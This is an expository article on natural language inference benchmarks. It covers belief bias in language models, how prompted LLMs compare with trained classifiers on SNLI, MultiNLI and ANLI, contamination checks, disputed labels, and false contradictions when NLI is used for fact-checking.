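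The researchers used pairs of short statements about the same two things. For example, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a randomly chosen one, which gave "George Bush resided in Texas". The hypothesis is still true, but it no longer follows from the premise. The researchers separately asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown. When a model had labelled the hypothesis true, the model was 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely to call the altered pair an entailment. A check by hand found that 9.6% of the altered pairs were accidental entailments, so a few of these answers were correct.

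Changing the names also had a large effect. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference remains valid if India and rice are replaced with Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, but 55.3% when they were replaced with other well-known names.

To estimate the effect on performance, McKenna and colleagues split the pairs by whether a model's judgement of whether the hypothesis was true pointed to the right label. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when the judgement pointed to the right label and 10.8 when it pointed to the wrong one. The corresponding scores were 65.5 and 8.1 for LLaMA, and 79.1 and 31.5 for PaLM. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

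Psychologists call the same tendency in people *belief bias* and often study it with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026) gave 160 syllogisms to 14 more recent models in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*. One argument is that all things with an engine need oil and cars need oil, so cars have engines. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. Another argument starts from the false premise that all mammals walk and validly concludes that whales walk.

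The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged validity correctly 99.6% of the time. It scored 100.0% when logic and believability agreed and 99.2% when they conflicted. Six of the models exceeded 95% overall.

Poddar and colleagues also report belief bias in 12 of the 14 models, with an average gap of 10.8 points between the two kinds of argument. That result is less secure. Half of the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable. Its totals imply this division:

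| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

A program that always answered "invalid" would be right on 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agree and on 20 of the 78 where they conflict, giving it a "belief bias" of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest reported gap, 46.9 points, and accepted only 16.2% of the valid arguments. Gemma 3 27B, which accepted nearly all the valid arguments and many invalid ones, had a gap of −13.7 points. Much of the variation between the weaker models may therefore come from a general tendency to favour one answer. This does not explain the near-perfect scores of the top models, because a model that strongly favoured either answer could not reach them.

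Models may not have overcome the influence of belief between 2023 and 2025. LLaMA and PaLM had only learned to predict text, while many of the later models had further training to follow instructions or to reason step by step. But GPT-3.5 had also been trained to follow instructions, and it did no better than PaLM when belief and label conflicted.

The tasks differ too. A syllogism's validity depends on its form, so a model can replace "cars" and "oil" with letters and apply a textbook rule. A model has to use what it knows about the words to see that living in Texas does not make someone a Texas politician, while setting aside what it knows about George Bush. McKenna and colleagues also measured belief by asking each model, whereas Poddar and colleagues decided which conclusions were believable. A fair comparison would give the altered premises from 2023 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, or the syllogisms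 to LLaMA-65B.

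## Large language models and trained classifiers in use

The networks that set the records on SNLI and MultiNLI had trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs from the same datasets. Many researchers now *prompt* a general language model instead: they describe the task, sometimes add a few solved examples, and ask for a label. A trained classifier and a prompted model can get different scores on the same test pairs even if they understand the sentences equally well.

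### Two ways to get a label

Training adjusts a classifier to match the gold labels, so it learns whatever helps to predict them, including how SNLI's workers interpreted "definitely false" and which words they favoured. Prompting doesn't change the model, so the model has to infer the labelling standard from the instructions and any examples in the prompt.

Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025), in *Commonsense on Demand*, discuss an SNLI pair in which the premise describes a woman with "a very big grin" and the hypothesis is "The woman has been shot". They argue that common sense rules the hypothesis out, because an injured person would normally look distressed. A classifier trained on SNLI was trained on many contradictions that depend on what is usual. A prompted model has to interpret the label, and could reasonably answer "neutral" if it takes "contradiction" to exclude something merely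 very unlikely.

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) lists MultiNLI scores for trained classifiers, from 84.6% for the smaller version of BERT in 2018 to 92.2% for T5 in 2019. When Zgreabăn and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with six examples, the models scored up to 20 points below trained classifiers on the original SNLI and MultiNLI pairs.

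Examples in the prompt can convey part of the standard, but they can also mislead. Dikaios and colleagues prompted five small models and found that when the prompt contained a single example, its label affected the accuracy of most of them. An entailment example worked best. A few examples that covered every label worked about as well as a larger number.

The two methods also overlap. SNLI and MultiNLI have been online for years, so a general model's training text may include their labelled training pairs.

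### Six models in 2024

In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested three Mistral models and three sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All six were base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. The prompt listed the labels as lettered options, and the researchers took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

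Without examples, the models did poorly on SNLI, MultiNLI, HANS and ANLI. One example raised accuracy sharply, and the gains levelled off at about ten examples. The best models reached 80% to 90% on some datasets, but none exceeded 70% on the third round of ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model.

High scores might have come from *contamination*, which occurs when test examples appear in a model's training text and the model can recall the answers. Madaan and colleagues checked for this in three steps:

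1. They split each test example into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculated what share of them belonged to a run of eight that also occurred in the training text.
2. They counted an example as contaminated if that share exceeded a threshold, and repeated the analysis with different thresholds.
3. They subtracted the model's accuracy on the uncontaminated examples from its accuracy on the whole test.

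For instance, if a model scored 85% on the whole test and 80% on the uncontaminated part, contamination would have added an estimated five points. The researchers found almost no such gain on SNLI or MultiNLI. At low thresholds, large parts of both datasets counted as contaminated, probably because the premises come from public sources. Nearly every ANLI example contained at least one matching run, so too few uncontaminated examples remained for a reliable comparison at the lowest thresholds.

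This is good evidence against simple recall, but it has two limits. The researchers ran the check on two models they trained themselves, not on the six in the main experiment. The smaller one never beat chance on SNLI or MultiNLI, so only the larger one could be used to test whether recall contributes to a high score. The researchers also checked only for test examples, but a model could have learned a dataset's labelling standard from the published training pairs.

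### Scores of newer models

According to Dikaios and colleagues, results for newer models are scarce because developers have moved to broader tests such as MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. For *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, researchers prompted eight models in 2026 without examples. The ANLI column gives the average of the three rounds:

| Model | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on NLI data | 87.8% | 56.1% |
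| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering | 71.8% | 77.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% |

The RoBERTa row has results from two networks, a smaller one trained on MultiNLI and a larger one trained on several datasets, including ANLI. Three of the prompted models now match or slightly beat the smaller network on MultiNLI, and most of the prompted models beat the larger one on ANLI.

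The models rank very differently on the two datasets. OLMo 3 7B is seven points ahead of GPT-4o on MultiNLI and 20 points behind it on ANLI. The OLMo models may have learned MultiNLI's standard from its published training pairs, which would explain both this difference and why their scores resemble RoBERTa's.

The researchers did not test that possibility, but they searched the training text of OLMo's previous version for the test examples. They found the premises of 21% of the MultiNLI pairs and 72% of those in ANLI's first round, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses in either dataset. That training text evidently included many of the sources, such as Wikipedia articles, but few complete test examples. Having a premise in the training text did not consistently help a model when the researchers deleted or shuffled words.

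Some of the low scores come from overusing one answer. On ordinary MultiNLI pairs, Muse Glimmer gave its most frequent answer 63% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 52%, but no label is correct for more than about 35% of the pairs. Overuse of one answer therefore accounts for at least 27 of Muse Glimmer's 33 points of error and at least 16 of DeepSeek's 26. A model that understood the sentences could still make such errors if it drew the line between two labels in a different place from the workers.

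Grok 4.7 has the highest ANLI score in the table and the second-lowest MultiNLI score. Reasoning step by step could help with the dates and facts in ANLI. It might lower the MultiNLI score, because a model that reasons for longer may notice unlikely exceptions that the workers ignored. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Grok differs from the other models in many other ways. The researchers gave it only the first 400 items of each task, so its MultiNLI score has a margin of error of about four points.

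For SNLI, Jayaweera and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that also reasons before it answers. They used 2,000 pairs from each dataset and put three examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of pairs that each model labelled correctly:

| Gold label | Llama, SNLI | gpt-oss, SNLI | Llama, ANLI | gpt-oss, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 96.0% | 86.3% | 73.3% | 65.8% |
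| contradiction | 53.4% | 47.5% | 63.3% | 63.9% |
| neutral | 57.1% | 95.8% | 51.4% | 76.1% |
| all pairs | 69.5% | 76.8% | 63.3% | 68.6% |

Both models score well below the 93.1% that a trained classifier had reached on SNLI by 2021. Gpt-oss labelled nearly all the neutral pairs correctly but missed more than half of the contradictions, although the prompt defined a contradiction as "definitely incorrect", much as SNLI's instructions had.

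In a second experiment, gpt-oss first wrote a sentence of relevant common sense and then labelled the pair with that sentence as context. It now correctly labelled 69.0% of the contradictions but only 73.9% of the neutral pairs, and its overall score rose by just over two points. The model evidently had much of the knowledge it needed. Writing it down made the model less likely to answer "neutral", which corrected some labels and made others wrong.

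A version that used the common-sense sentence only where another language model judged it helpful scored 85.3%. That model was given the gold label before judging, so the method cannot be used on unlabelled pairs.

### Failed inferences or a different standard

Some of these answers seem defensible when examined individually. Jayaweera and colleagues give an SNLI premise in which a person in orange clothing "rests above a metro entrance", with the hypothesis that someone is standing near a metro station. The gold label is entailment. A model answered "neutral", giving the poor reason that the person was above the entrance and not near it. But a resting person may be sitting, so "neutral" is the correct label on a strict reading.

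In one ANLI example, the premise says that in 1998 the Canadian physician Maurice Généreux became the first doctor in North America to be convicted of assisting a suicide, and that Jack Kevorkian's conviction followed in 1999. The hypothesis is that Kevorkian's actions influenced Généreux. The gold label is contradiction, but the model answered "neutral" because the passage gives only the order of the convictions. The model's answer seems better, because Kevorkian had been helping patients to die since 1990, six years before Généreux's offence, and so could have influenced him.

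Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on MultiNLI by hand and found that every one involved some ambiguity or room for interpretation. In the premise of one pair, the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign "would be better than working on Bob's". The hypothesis is that the speaker thought they would like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The gold label is neutral, but the model answered "entailment", as did 66 of the 100 people who labelled the pair for ChaosNLI.

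The published examples all come from ChaosNLI, whose pairs had already divided the original voters. These examples may therefore make the errors look more excusable than usual. Scores on the disputed MultiNLI pairs are a better guide. The same model matched 64.0% of the original labels there and 69.7% of the majority labels from 100 new votes. Relabelling therefore removed some of its errors, but it still disagreed with the new majority on about three pairs in ten.

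Trained classifiers also tend to fail on disputed pairs. Zgreabăn and colleagues found 30 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs that every trained classifier in their study got wrong, and people had disagreed widely about 66% of them. In one pair, two people "sign copies of books" in the premise, and the hypothesis is that they are signing "their latest novel". Three of five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people who sign books have usually written them. But the books in the premise may not be novels, or may not be their latest.

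If the models' main problem were inference, they should also struggle with new pairs whose labels are clear. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* tested this with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the eight models could have seen. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MultiNLI's style and some with instructions to avoid well-known clues such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without knowing the intended answers. The researchers kept only pairs for which the volunteers' labels matched the intended one and nobody had reported a problem.

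The eight models scored 98% to 100% on the 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 93% to 98% on the 148 without the clues. Grok 4.7 scored 98.2% on the first group, compared with 71.8% on MultiNLI itself. This suggests that many of its MultiNLI errors involve unclear labels or a different standard. But language models probably write more typical, and so easier, examples than people do, and most of the new pairs had only one human label. The 26-point gap therefore does not measure how many MultiNLI labels are doubtful.

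The same pairs also show that models can use clues in the wording without having seen the test. After the researchers deleted all the nouns, the models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the pairs in MultiNLI's style and 37% to 57% on the others. The models also scored high on intact pairs without the clues, so they don't need the clues to reach the right label.

A score can also depend almost entirely on the standard used to define a correct answer. In the syllogism study by Poddar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged validity almost perfectly, but it scored about 52% when the correct answer depended on whether the conclusion was believable. Validity and believability agree on about half of the arguments, so a model that judged validity perfectly would score 51% by the believability standard.

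The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI has released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of computation, with a certificate from the proof checker Lean. An imperfect NLI score therefore cannot by itself show that a model does not reason.

### Checking facts and summaries

The choice between "neutral" and "contradiction" matters a great deal when NLI classifiers are used to check summaries and claims. To check a summary, a program takes the source document as the premise and each statement in the summary as a hypothesis. "Entailment" means that the document supports the statement, "contradiction" means that the statement conflicts with the document, and "neutral" means that the statement adds information that isn't in the document. To check a claim that has no source document, the program first searches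 for relevant text and uses what it finds as premises.

The coreference assumption is that the premise and hypothesis describe the same people and events. It is usually safe for a summary, which is meant to describe the same events as its source, but much less safe for search results, which often concern someone or something else.

Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, built a test set called RefNLI to measure the effect. They took claims from two fact-checking datasets, FEVER and VitaminC, and retrieved ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. A RoBERTa classifier trained on several NLI datasets then compared every retrieved sentence with the claim. The researchers left out sentences from the Wikipedia page known to contain the relevant evidence. They then hand-labelled a random sample of 1,143 of the remaining pairs that the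 classifier had called entailment or contradiction.

They judged 905 pairs to be neutral, 66 to be contradictions and 37 to be entailments. The other 135 were ambiguous because the label depended on what a word referred to. For example, one claim is that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001, and the retrieved sentence says that "he" made his directorial debut in 2009. The sentence contradicts the claim only if "he" is Khan. When three of the researchers labelled 102 of the pairs separately, their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83.

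In a typical neutral pair, the claim is "Wales has a large region rich in coal deposits" and the second sentence describes explorations that found signs of rare-earth elements. RoBERTa classified the pair as a contradiction. But coal isn't a rare-earth element, so the second sentence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, wherever the explorations took place.

Chen and colleagues then trained the network T5-large on different NLI datasets and tested it on these pairs. For comparison, they prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model, with eight examples. The counts below follow from their published percentages and exclude the ambiguous pairs:

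| Model | Contradiction verdicts | Correct ones, out of 66 | Share of verdicts correct | Neutral pairs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on SNLI | 738 | 62 | 8% | 22% |
| T5, trained on MultiNLI | 568 | 62 | 11% | 42% |
| T5, trained on ANLI | 315 | 60 | 19% | 67% |
| T5, trained on five datasets | 387 | 61 | 16% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, prompted | 106 | 39 | 37% | 90% |

The model trained on SNLI alone found 94% of the contradictions, but only because it labelled nearly three quarters of all pairs as contradictions. A fact-checker relying on it would have received 738 warnings, 676 of them false. Gemini was right much more often when it reported a contradiction, but it found only 59% of the contradictions.

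SNLI's labels explain this behaviour well. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a black race car starts up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is that a man is driving down a lonely road. All five annotators called this a contradiction, which depends on the coreference assumption. A classifier trained on many such pairs learns to label mismatched sentences as contradictions, so it gives the same label when it compares a claim with a sentence about something else.

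To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues removed entailments and contradictions from the combined training data if the two sentences shared 15% or less of the pair's distinct words, since those labels were the most likely to depend on the assumption. They then rebalanced the labels and retrained the network. After retraining, 20% of the network's contradiction verdicts were correct, up from 16%, and it recognised 69% of neutral pairs, up from 54%. However, it found 85% of contradictions, down from 92%.

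These changes fit the explanation but support it only weakly, because retraining mostly made the network more likely to answer "neutral". A measure of how well the network's probabilities separate one label from the rest, regardless of the threshold used, rose by one point for neutral pairs and by 0.3 points for contradictions.

The figures for RefNLI also exaggerate how often classifiers raise false alarms in normal use. The dataset includes only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled as entailment or contradiction, so it lacks the easy neutral pairs. The T5 networks were trained on much the same data as RoBERTa and probably share many of its mistakes. Gemini did not have that disadvantage, so part of its lead may come from how the researchers chose the pairs.

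Contradictions were rare in the sample, which further lowered the share of the SNLI model's contradiction verdicts that were correct. If half the pairs had been contradictions and the model had made errors at the same rates, about 57% of those verdicts would have been correct.

Some evidence doesn't depend on this selection. When Chen and colleagues ran RoBERTa on all the retrieved sentences for FEVER's development claims, it labelled sentences from irrelevant pages as contradictions much more often than as entailments. False contradictions are therefore a real problem with retrieved text, though RefNLI cannot show how common they are.

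Researchers also use NLI classifiers to measure other things, such as whether a language model's explanation of an SNLI label covers the same steps as a person's. *GIER* (2025) counted a human step as covered if an NLI classifier was more than 80% confident that a step in the model's explanation either entailed or contradicted it. A classifier that mistakes unrelated steps for contradictions would make the model's explanations look more complete than they are.

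*ConflictScore* (2026) describes a method for detecting conflicting evidence about a claim. The method splits a text into claims and uses a language model to judge whether each piece of evidence supports or contradicts them. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, accuracy was above 90% overall, both where the evidence conflicted and where it did not.

The researchers examined 50 of the errors by hand, about a third of the total. They attributed 11 to internally inconsistent passages, six to faulty inference by the model and five to confusion about which person or thing a text meant. Many of the other 28, possibly all of them, came from mistakes in the human labels.

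A high score does not guarantee that a model has used the evidence. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* also tested five models on 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that supplies passages with the evidence for each answer. Without the passages, the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, probably because they had learned many of the answers in training. Relying on learned answers is legitimate when the task is to answer a question, but a fact-checking program that did so could report that a passage supports a claim merely because the claim is true.
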